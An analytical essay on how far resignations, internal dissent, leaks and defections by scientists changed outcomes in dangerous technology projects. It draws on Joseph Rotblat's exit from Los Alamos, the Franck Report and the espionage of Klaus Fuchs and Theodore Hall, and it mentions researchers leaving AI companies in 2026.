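# Quitting, leaking and whistleblowing in dangerous technology projects: when it changed outcomes

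## How to judge the effect of one person's exit or disclosure

Scientists, engineers and officials who work on dangerous technologies have sometimes quit their projects, reported them to superiors or regulators, leaked their secrets to the press, or taken what they knew to a rival state. Cases range from the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, through Cold War weapons programmes, to Google and to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the "frontier AI companies" that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Some of these people became famous, but it is harder to judge whether they changed the outcome, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had stayed and kept quiet.

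### Kinds of act

Resignation means leaving a project by choice. It is public if the person openly gives their reasons, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when leaving Anthropic in September 2026, and silent if not. Internal dissent means objecting through memos, petitions or superiors while staying in the job. Thousands of Google employees did this in 2018 by signing a letter against the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Leaking means giving confidential information to the press or public without permission, as Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 with a secret history of the Vietnam War. Defection means taking one's knowledge or loyalty to a rival state or organisation, as the Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected to Britain in 1989.

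Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Near and Miceli's 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence* mentions a US Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts and then complained of an involuntary transfer. The paper's definition, which became the most common in the field, is narrower than the one above. It covers illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices and excludes staff who merely suggest improvements to a lawful policy they dislike. Including danger matters for weapons and AI because governments authorised most of the weapons programmes, and an AI company can take large risks without breaking a law. A leaker can also be a whistleblower, as was Deep Throat, the anonymous source in the Watergate scandal.

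The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler division in a 1970 book. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up essay first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) concluded that he had been too timid in recommending voice. Managers get detailed information from complaints but learn almost nothing from a silent exit. The difference is greatest when the producer is still learning how to provide the service. Hirschman's example was day care for small children, and a laboratory building something unprecedented is in much the same position.

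Managers may not notice the discontent behind resignations. Hirschman described customers who keep switching between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen to companies that hire one another's unhappy researchers.

Exit can also reduce protest from within. Hirschman cited a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, in which provinces with little emigration had more labour militancy and a larger socialist vote. By analogy, when a project's most worried staff resign, the remaining staff may be easier to manage, an effect that those who resign seldom see.

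Some people quit and speak out at different times. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay on Hirschman's book at fifty, recalls that James Mattis resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after profound disagreements with President Trump, but did not criticise him publicly until June 2020. An assessment made in 2019 would have counted the resignation but missed the criticism.

### Five ways to change an outcome

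The most obvious effect of a departure is that the project loses a worker, and perhaps the only person who understood a particular component.

Disclosure, by contrast, works by putting facts in front of someone with power, such as a minister, a judge or a company board. Near and Miceli include this dependence in their definition of a whistleblower, who lacks the authority to stop the practice. They break the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the practice, and whether to punish the whistleblower. In their model, an organisation is more likely to halt a practice if it has an alternative and expects to be harmed by inaction. It is more likely to retaliate if it depends little on the whistleblower or sees no alternative to the practice. Whistleblowers are therefore probably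 at greater risk of retaliation in a project whose leaders believe they are in a race, since those leaders may see no alternative to continuing.

A resignation or disclosure can signal alarm to colleagues and the public even if it contains no new facts. People know that resigning means giving something up, so they may take the warning more seriously than a memo. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), the difference this time was that important employees still at Anthropic openly backed the warning of a possible race to catastrophe. Benton, a former colleague, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he had meant to write about his own departure at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made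 him want to say more now. This is unusually direct evidence that one person's act influenced another's, but it only shows an effect on the timing and content of an essay.

Fourth, the person may speed up a rival project by giving it designs or taking a job there. The rival can gain far more than the first project loses, because the first project still has any secrets that were copied.

Finally, leaving frees a person to do other work. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, spent decades afterwards working against nuclear weapons. The benefits of such work can come long after the original project has ended.

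### The counterfactual and the replacement

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person had not acted. The effect of a resignation depends largely on who fills the post. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. The EA Forum, a discussion site on how to do the most good, describes this as a comparison with the next most likely candidate for the position. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If the runner-up for the job would have saved nine, the doctor saves one additional life a week by taking it.

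The same subtraction applies to harm. A researcher who quits a dangerous project prevents only the work that the replacement fails to do, and the replacement may do more. MacAskill discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George can take a job at a chemical weapons factory or leave it to someone who would do it with far greater zeal. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George, but it is a reason of integrity, and refusing does not reduce the number of weapons. MacAskill's example on the other side is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

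One departure may remove little labour from a project. Suppose 100 equally productive researchers have 24 months of work left, and one leaves on the first day. The post stays empty for 3 months, so the project loses 3 researcher-months. It loses another 2.1 because the replacement works at 90% of the leaver's rate for the other 21 months. At the planned finish, the team is 5.1 researcher-months short. It now completes 99.9 researcher-months of work per month, so it finishes 5.1 ÷ 99.9, or about 0.05 months (a day and a half), late.

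More generally, let *k* of *N* researchers leave a project with *T* months to run. Their posts stay empty for *g* months, and the replacements work at a fraction *q* of the old rate. Then

delay = *k* × [*g* + (1 − *q*)(*T* − *g*)] ÷ (*N* − *k* + *kq*).

Changing the assumptions gives a sense of the range, with *N* at 100 and *T* at 24 throughout:

| Who leaves | Replacement | Change in finishing date |
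|---|---|---|
| One researcher | After 3 months, 90% as productive | A day and a half later |
| One researcher | None | About a week later |
| One researcher | After 3 months, 20% more productive | About nine hours earlier |
| Twenty together | After 3 months, 90% as productive | About a month later |
| Twenty together | After 12 months, 70% as productive | About 3.3 months later |

The third row shows George's predicament. With these figures, a replacement more than one-seventh better than the leaver makes up for the whole vacancy.

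The leaver has 24 months of labour to use elsewhere, while the project loses 5.1 months. What the leaver does next can therefore easily matter more than the gap left behind, although someone else might have filled the new post too. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, also criticises the simple comparison because each person who moves leaves another vacancy, so one decision sets off a chain of replacements. If the project's new hire comes from a rival weapons laboratory, the rival slows down, but if they come from a hospital, some of the loss falls on patients.

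### Where the calculation fails

The sum assumes that researchers are interchangeable and that their work adds up. The first assumption fails when skills are rare. If all progress depends on one specialist and the post stays empty for 3 months, the project can lose the full 3 months, nearly sixty times the result above. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had promoted the idea of replaceability, partly retreated from it in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), which notes that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable and that confidence in a low estimate of someone's impact requires much more detailed analysis. The sum can also overstate the delay. If scarce materials or machines set the pace, losing one researcher may cause none.

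The second assumption does not fit leaders well. A director who makes the other 99 researchers 5% more productive adds almost five researchers' worth of output on top of their own work, and may also decide which projects exist. People who leave together can do more damage than the same number leaving separately, because they take shared knowledge with them and the employer must fill many posts at once. The delay more than triples between the last two rows of the table, where the only change is how well the employer copes.

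The sum is almost useless for judging acts whose effect comes from revealing information. One document can stop a programme that a hundred resignations would barely slow, or it can change nothing. Its effect depends on whether someone else would have revealed the same thing, and how much later. Even a secret that many people know may not come out, because, as Near and Miceli observe, many witnesses to wrongdoing never report it. Hirschman gives one reason, which is that people who care a good deal about a public issue often wait for someone else to act. A witness may therefore be harder to replace than a worker. The opposite danger, known as the unilateralist's curse, is that when many people share a secret, the least cautious one decides for all of them whether to reveal it.

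A public resignation combines the two kinds of effect. If it deters recruits, the project takes longer to fill vacancies and hires weaker replacements, even for posts the person never held.

### Five questions for each case

Historical cases are easier to compare if each one answers the same questions:

1. What did the person do?
2. What was the act meant to achieve?
3. What followed?
4. What was already under way?
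5. When did the evidence come in?

The second question is there so that we don't judge people by a goal they did not have. Someone who leaves for George's reason, to avoid taking part, succeeds by leaving, whatever happens to the project. The fourth is about what would have happened without the person's act. Documents can sometimes help answer it, for example by showing that budgets were already falling, a rival was already close or an investigation was already open. The fifth concerns the hindsight lag, the time between an act and when there is enough good evidence to judge its effect. With secret programmes the lag can last decades, and the person had to choose without that evidence.

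The third and fourth questions need separate answers because the order of events does not show cause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post in September 2026, and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier AI companies in the same period fed the surge. Anyone looking only at the dates could credit the resignation with all of it. A resignation and a later change may also have a common cause, since people tend to resign when a project is going badly or growing more alarming, and those conditions can lead managers and governments to act regardless of the resignation.

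Better evidence comes from minutes or testimony showing that the people who made the later decision knew of the exit or disclosure, took it seriously and changed their plans because of it. Timing can at least rule out the act as a cause, if they had decided before it happened. Comparison with a similar project where nobody quit or spoke up also helps, though close matches are rare.

Even careful study of individual cases does not correct for how those cases were selected. Ethical Systems' research guide *Internal Reporting* states that the great majority of employees who report a bad practice tell someone inside the organisation and do not want bad publicity for it. Employees typically go to the press or a government agency later, after the organisation has punished or discouraged internal reports. Yet most of the case studies that Near and Miceli reviewed were about people who had gone public.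 The well-known cases are therefore drawn heavily from organisations where internal dissent had already failed, and they leave out engineers whose memos got a fault fixed without publicity.

Other selection effects favour successful cases. Writers return to disclosures that preceded a dramatic change and forget the rest. People who expected to achieve nothing also presumably tended to stay silent. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees, which Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents put the prospect of being effective among the two most important motives for reporting, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. The people who held back may therefore not have had the same effect if they had acted.

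These filters do not predictably cancel out, so nobody can estimate a success rate from a list of famous names. A complete list would be better. Hirschman described a project by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband to collect every resignation since 1900, including silent ones, from the cabinet and certain other top posts in the United States and Britain, and to see whether speaking out affected a person's return to office. Such a count is possible for cabinets because their membership is public. Weapons laboratories and private companies seldom publish the names of everyone who left, let alone the reasons.

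## Joseph Rotblat's resignation and the scientists who stayed, 1944–46

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico, in December 1944. The official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He did not write publicly until 1985 that he had left because Germany no longer had a bomb project to fear. He has since become the standard example of a scientist who quit on principle, though work on the bomb continued without him and most of his colleagues never knew why he had left.

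### Why he joined and why he left

Rotblat realised in early 1939 that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible. In a 1985 essay quoted by The Independent, he compared his first reaction to ignoring the early symptoms of a fatal disease. In August 1939 he took his rough calculations to his professor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989) that Wertenstein found no error in them and would not have done such work himself, but left the choice to Rotblat. Germany then overran Poland within weeks, which convinced Rotblat to work on the bomb. He wanted it as a deterrent, reasoning that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the other side had one too. He asked James Chadwick, who led the physicists at Liverpool, for permission to begin. Even at this stage he was replaceable, since Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls soon began working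 on the problem independently in Birmingham.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 with Chadwick's British team. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes "a disagreeable shock" that March. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, the common enemy. Rotblat also had long talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West.

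Rotblat's accounts of Groves's remark differed. In the 1985 essay he admitted that he was unsure of the exact words. In 1989 he said Groves had described the aim as one purpose of the project, but in an interview with Maurizi, in *IL MIO NO ALL’ATOMICA*, it was the "main purpose". The gist is credible, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. But Rotblat kept working for months after the dinner. Shortly before his death in 2005, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany.

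Chadwick brought him that news. Rotblat said this happened in October 1944 and kept to that date when Sherwin questioned it, although the main Allied discovery came in November. His memory for dates was imperfect. He recalled arriving at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book shows him in Washington, on his way there, on 25 February. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, pointed this out in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2012 post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*.

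When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick dossier. It accused Rotblat of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting a woman in Santa Fe to help her, with Chadwick's permission but against security rules. The agents had invented conversations and dated them, so Rotblat could prove them false, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. The chief still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and according to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened him with arrest if he did. The same officials had missed Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the laboratory who were passing its secrets to Moscow.

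Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, doubts that Rotblat left only for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein reports a talk in which Brown argued that the British had pushed him out. French scientists on the Canadian side of the project wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. This caused a row between Washington and London, which Chadwick could calm by removing the non-British members of his team. Rotblat was one of them, having refused to give up Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" in having him back at Liverpool, where his experience with cyclotrons was badly needed. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with parts of Rotblat's account.

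Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick had been unhappy about the request and had warned of trouble with the Americans. That fits poorly with the idea that Rotblat was pushed out, though it is his own testimony, given 45 years later. Probably both men wanted the move, for different reasons. Brown calls the departure "no less noble" for being complicated. It was also not a complete break with weapons work, since for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British bomb programme.

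### The race with Germany that was not there

Allied scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1939. Researchers in Germany had split uranium the year before, and many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Alsos Mission*, 2014). Lamperti's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012) argues that the Allies would have done better not to build the bomb, but that nobody could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941. By the end of 1942, however, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme around it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*), so the Manhattan Project had no serious competitor for most of its existence.

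A few people in Britain may have learned this almost at once. Lustig's *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* recounts a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for the British intelligence service MI6, reported the German decision when it was made. The claim is thinly documented, and MI6 would not confirm that it had a file on Rosbaud.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe. Physicists in Italy guessed that a German bomb would take at least a decade. After the liberation of Paris in August 1944, Joliot-Curie told the team that the Germans had made little progress. In November the team found papers at Strasbourg that led its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, to conclude that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Norris thinks Groves was finally convinced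 around the end of that month. In April 1945 the Allies captured about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of the supply in Europe, which removed the last serious doubt. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, while Houghton dates the discovery to 1944, mostly because they differ on how certain the Allies had to be to count as knowing.

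According to Norris, Groves tried to keep the news from scientists so that they would carry on working. Rotblat heard it early because Chadwick was well connected. Chadwick had once asked Rotblat to calculate whether the Germans could make enough radioactive material to poison London, and Rotblat had found that they could not.

But Rotblat had partly reached the conclusion without secret intelligence. He saw how much labour, money and industry the Americans were putting into the project, and judged that a Germany fighting for survival could hardly do the same. Anyone at Los Alamos could have reasoned this way by mid-1944. But the argument could not rule out a German short cut, so he stayed until Chadwick's news arrived.

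By then the bomb had another purpose. Early in 1945 Goudsmit told an army major who worked for Groves that it was wonderful the Americans would not have to use their bomb. Lamperti quotes the major as replying, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it."

### The colleagues who stayed

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test of the bomb. The surrender made it clear, even to scientists who had seen no intelligence reports, that the race with Germany was over, but the scientists kept working. "Nobody slowed up a bit," recalled Robert Wilson, a physicist who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked.

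In his essay, Rotblat gave several reasons why other scientists stayed, drawn from conversations before he left and long afterwards. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and scientists who gave this reason wanted to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists on the project were content to let other people decide how to use their work. His account is a personal impression, since he could not discuss the question openly in 1944.

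Wilson also had doubts. He organised a meeting at Los Alamos on the bomb's impact on civilisation, at which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued for continuing even if Germany was beaten. Oppenheimer thought the world had to see the bomb's power to find ways of controlling it. Wilson let himself be persuaded and later regretted it. Twenty-five years after the test, still unaware that a member of his own group had left, he wrote that at least one of the hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos might have been expected to leave.

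Wilson's remark that stopping was "not in the air" is the best evidence of what the order of silence achieved. A public resignation might have led scientists to consider stopping, although Wilson, who had a Quaker background, was unusually receptive to the idea, and Groves would hardly have let the news spread.

The loss of Rotblat's labour had a negligible effect on the schedule. He left on 8 December 1944, 220 days before the Trinity test. If Los Alamos had 300 equally useful scientists and nobody replaced him, his absence would have delayed the test by 220 ÷ 299 days, or about 18 hours. The real delay was probably zero, because the schedule depended on deliveries of plutonium and on shaping explosives to crush it evenly. Rotblat measured the gamma rays given off in fission, and he told Sherwin that the explosives were far from his field.

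Holdren, in *Retrospective*, called Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, while Calogero and Hinde (2006), in *Joseph Rotblat*, wrote "perhaps the only". The cautious wording is better because Rotblat's motive stayed out of the public record for forty years, and anyone else who left for the same reason would have been under the same pressure to invent a different one. Some physicists had also objected earlier by never joining, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, partly because he disliked bombing but mainly because he thought radar mattered more to winning the war. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos over the purpose of the bomb, and he may also have had other motives.

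### Objecting from inside, June and July 1945

The strongest internal dissent came from the project's Chicago laboratory, which had built the first nuclear reactor. The laboratory had finished its main work by 1945, so its scientists had more time to think about what would follow. In June, a committee under the physicist James Franck completed a report. The committee included Leo Szilárd, who had helped start the American project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the text. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee feared that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race.

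Franck took the report to Washington for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, but had to leave it with an aide. Stimson may never have read it. Within days, though, his four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration and reported that they could think of none likely to end the war. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

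Szilárd tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition dated 17 July, signed by himself and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Szilárd had softened the petition's opposition to the bomb from an earlier draft to win more support. The petition went up through the project's chain of command, and Groves's office held it until 1 August, after the order to attack had gone out on 25 July. Truman was then at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and he did not see the petition before the bombing.

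Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, had meanwhile asked for a poll of its scientists. On 12 July, 150 of them chose among five options:

| Preferred use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever was militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| A demonstration in the United States before Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
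| A public demonstration only, with no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

About 72% wanted some kind of demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. But nobody had defined a "military demonstration in Japan", and some voters may have taken it to mean an attack on a real target. Compton later counted everyone who chose the first three options and wrote that 87% had supported military use, at least if other means failed. Opponents of the bombing could cite the same poll for the opposite conclusion. Compton sent the results to Groves's deputy on 24 July, one day before the order to attack.

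None of these efforts changed the decision, even though the dissenters asked only for restraint in using the bomb, not for an end to the project. They failed because they could reach the president only through officials who had already made up their minds and wanted to end the war quickly. Secrecy prevented them from appealing to Congress or the press. The most senior scientists, whose advice Stimson did hear, disagreed with them.

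### The lobby for civilian control, 1945–46

After Hiroshima the bomb was public knowledge, and scientists could campaign openly. In October 1945 the War Department sent Congress the May–Johnson bill to set up a permanent atomic agency. Serving military officers could have held the agency's top posts, and scientists could have faced long prison terms for breaching secrecy. The House committee held one day of hearings on the bill. After scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge protested, it reluctantly held a second, at which Szilárd testified.

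The local groups combined into what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to senators and journalists, and found allies among churches, unions and civic groups. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to put the agency under civilian control. Truman backed the bill and signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over from the army the following January.

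Many of the same scientists had failed completely the summer before. One difference was that Congress was still undecided, whereas the War Department had all but decided by June 1945. Congress also gave the scientists an audience outside Groves's control, and some of its members stood to gain from listening, including McMahon, a first-term senator who had made atomic energy his subject. The scientists were now asking politicians to choose between two bills that both kept the bomb, whereas a demonstration would have meant giving up a surprise attack in the middle of a war. This fits Near and Miceli's model of whistleblowing, which predicts that organisations give way more readily when they have an alternative.

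The scientists' standing had also changed. In July 1945 they were employees offering unwanted advice, but by October they were famous and hardly anyone else could explain the bomb. They did not need to be unanimous in opposing the May–Johnson bill, which Oppenheimer had at first endorsed.

The scientists cannot take all the credit, because Truman's budget officials disliked the May–Johnson bill for their own reasons, chiefly that it gave the president too little control over the agency. Without the scientists' protest, however, the House might well have passed the bill before any opposition formed. The protest gave McMahon time to write his alternative, and this is much stronger evidence of influence than anything that survives from the previous summer.

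The victory was also narrower than "civilian control" suggests. The armed forces kept a liaison committee, and the Act allowed the death penalty for some atomic spying. The new commission went on making bombs. Wellerstein describes how its liberal leaders repeatedly tried and failed to loosen the secrecy rules in the first few years. International control, the Franck committee's main concern, failed when the United Nations could not agree on a plan.

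### What Rotblat did next

Rotblat was in Liverpool when he learned of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics. In 1946 he helped found the British Atomic Scientists' Association. He recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) that after Britain decided to make its own bomb, vice presidents close to the establishment all but vetoed the association's antinuclear statements.

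In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat explained the new weapon on BBC television, and a few months later he met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust. About 60% of it was rare-earth isotopes, which are typical products of fission. A bomb that got most of its energy from fusion should not have left so many. Rotblat inferred that the bomb had a third stage, in which fusion set off further fission and produced enormous fallout, which American officials were trying to conceal. He published the finding despite official opposition.

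What Rotblat said alarmed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had appeared on the same programme. Russell drafted a warning about nuclear war, which Einstein signed shortly before his death. It was published in July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, with Rotblat among its eleven signatories. The manifesto called for a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Twenty-two scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957, and their meetings grew into a permanent movement. Rotblat ran it as secretary general until the early 1970s and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

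Calogero and Hinde write that Pugwash is widely credited with easing the way to the major arms-control agreements of the Cold War. They were Rotblat's friends, writing his obituary, and the claim is hard to check because the meetings were private and officials had many other sources of advice. Pugwash could plausibly have had this influence, because the Soviet Academy of Sciences sent leading physicists such as Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, whom the Soviet government listened to, at a time when Western scientists had few other ways of reaching that government.

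Rotblat could have done nearly all of this without resigning. The public didn't know his reasons until 1985, when he wrote the essay only because John Holdren, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pressed him to. In the 1950s, his work on the bomb was what counted. Russell asked him to chair the press conference for the manifesto because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could take technical questions. The fallout study used no inside knowledge. Rabinowitch, who had stayed on the project, planned the agenda of the first Pugwash conference with Rotblat, and Szilárd attended it.

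Resigning did not give him much extra time either, since the war ended eight months later and many of his colleagues went home too. It also hurt him, because the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Resigning may have strengthened his own commitment, though nobody can measure that. The story certainly added to his moral authority after 1985, but Pugwash was almost thirty years old by then.

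## Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall: passing the bomb to Moscow

In October 1944, the month Rotblat said he learned that Germany had no bomb, Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who was turning 19, took leave in New York and looked for a Soviet agent. His colleague Klaus Fuchs had already been passing secrets to Moscow for about two years, but neither knew the other was a spy. Both stayed in their jobs, so the Manhattan Project lost no labour. They gave the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test on 29 August 1949. Historians disagree about how much the two men sped up that test, and about whether an earlier Soviet bomb made war less likely.

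### What they passed on, and when

Fuchs was a communist who fled Nazi Germany for Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 as an assistant to Rudolf Peierls and, according to his later confession, began giving information to Soviet intelligence the following year. He moved to New York with Peierls in late 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he did many of the main calculations for the plutonium bomb. Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia, carried his reports to Soviet officers. The reports covered the bomb's design, ways of enriching uranium and the plan to test a bomb in July 1945. Fuchs also reported how fast the Americans were producing plutonium and enriched uranium, so Moscow could estimate the number of American bombs. He returned to Britain in 1946, became head of theoretical physics at the Harwell research centre, and kept spying until early 1949. By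 then he was also reporting on the hydrogen bomb, but the American design he knew about did not work.

Hall joined the project from Harvard at eighteen, reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and ran experiments for the same plutonium bomb. His former roommate Saville Sax helped him find a Soviet contact in New York and became his first courier. The Associated Press's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* summarises the findings of Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, whose book *Bombshell* (1997) is about Hall. They concluded that Hall was the first to tell the Soviets the principle behind the plutonium bomb, in late 1944, and that he supplied more details twice in 1945. His reports were less extensive and less precise than Fuchs's.

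The army withdrew Hall's security clearance in June 1946 because of his left-wing reading and a joking letter from his sister-in-law about the bomb, without realising he was a spy. He moved to the University of Chicago, where, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he passed on information about hydrogen bomb research.

### Why they did it

Hall did not explain himself publicly until the 1990s. In a statement for *Bombshell*, he wrote that in 1944 he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly" if a depression followed the war. He feared that the United States might turn fascist and use its monopoly to menace other countries, as Nazi Germany had done. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of this account because it was easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944. He thinks Hall's ego as a clever teenager may have played a large part.

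Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took notes from the agency's archives that include what Hall told his Soviet contact in 1944. Hall wanted the Soviet Union to follow the bomb's progress so that at a peace conference it would not be in "the position of a power subjected to blackmail". If the contact reported him accurately, Hall was already thinking about the balance of power. But he also said that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon, so he was hardly neutral. His words are inconsistent with his later claim that he had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed.

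Niels Bohr also worried about a secret American monopoly. He urged President Roosevelt to share information with Moscow, and the FBI watched him for it, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. Bohr's appeal achieved nothing, and Hall had no access to presidents.

Fuchs had worked for the Communist Party since his student days. In his confession he described keeping his friendships in one compartment of his mind and his spying in another, and called the result "a controlled schizophrenia". He had shared atomic research with only one other government, the Soviet Union's, but when Peierls visited him in custody and asked why he had done it, Fuchs replied that such knowledge should belong to the whole world.

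### How much time the Soviet Union gained

Soviet leaders made little use of their intelligence at first. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that a British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Soviet leaders did not act on it for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's research, says that Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but still felt no urgency.

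Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. By then everyone knew that such a weapon worked, and the US government had published an official history, the Smyth Report, which Soviet engineers used as a general guide. Some of what the spies passed on would therefore have reached Moscow anyway.

Soviet authorities had always maintained that their scientists built the bomb without help. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian foreign intelligence service acknowledged that the scientists had used stolen information, but insisted that the physicists had done most of the work. Some retired intelligence officers claimed a larger share of the credit. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*.

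Yuli Khariton, who had directed the Soviet bomb-design laboratory, said that the stolen plans had brought the Soviet test forward by two or three years. He told Higgins this in an interview for *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, when he was 89 and angry about the intelligence officers' boasts. His estimate is good evidence because he had strong reason to play down the spies' help. Few of his colleagues could have said how much the spying helped, because Kurchatov had passed off stolen ideas as his own and many scientists believed that another secret Soviet team was working on the same problems.

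Others have estimated the gain from different evidence. Fuchs gave investigators a figure after his arrest, and Holloway published one in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), by the historian Michael Gordin, questioned whether there was any gain.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, 1950 | At least one year, probably several | The Soviets could develop the weapon while they were still producing the plutonium |
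| Khariton, early 1990s | Two or three years | His memory of directing the design work |
| Holloway, 1994 | Two or three years | A judgement that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb alone by 1951 or 1952 |
| Albright and Kunstel, 1997 | Two to five years | The value of two matching accounts, from Hall and Fuchs |
| Gordin, 2009 | Possibly none | The effort Soviet scientists spent on checking the stolen data |

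Holloway had interviewed Khariton for his research, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Holloway's figure also rests on informed judgement rather than a detailed reconstruction of the schedule. He gives weight to the strength of Soviet physics, which had made real progress on chain reactions before the German invasion stopped the work in 1941.

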